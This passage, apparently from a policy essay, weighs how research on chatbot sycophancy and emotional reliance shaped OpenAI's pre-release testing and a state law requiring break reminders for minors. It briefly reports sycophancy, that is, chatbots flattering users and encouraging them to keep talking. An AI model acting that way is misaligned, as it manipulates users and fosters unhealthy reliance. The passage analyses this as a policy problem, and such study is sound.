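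The case that research had an influence is stronger for the details of the remedies. The work on sycophancy gave legislators a reason to regulate how chatbots encourage people to keep talking. The research on emotional reliance helped OpenAI define a problem that it now tests for before releasing a model. Those tests became routine only after a public failure in April and a lawsuit in August, so research seems to have determined what OpenAI measured more than when it acted.

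Research had less influence on the final law. Legislators removed the rule against features that encourage heavy use, the part with the clearest link to the sycophancy research. They kept a reminder every three hours for minors, but the March trial doesn't support that interval, since its participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. Before the first reports reach the state in 2027, OpenAI could test whether reminders help by randomly assigning some consenting heavy users to take breaks.
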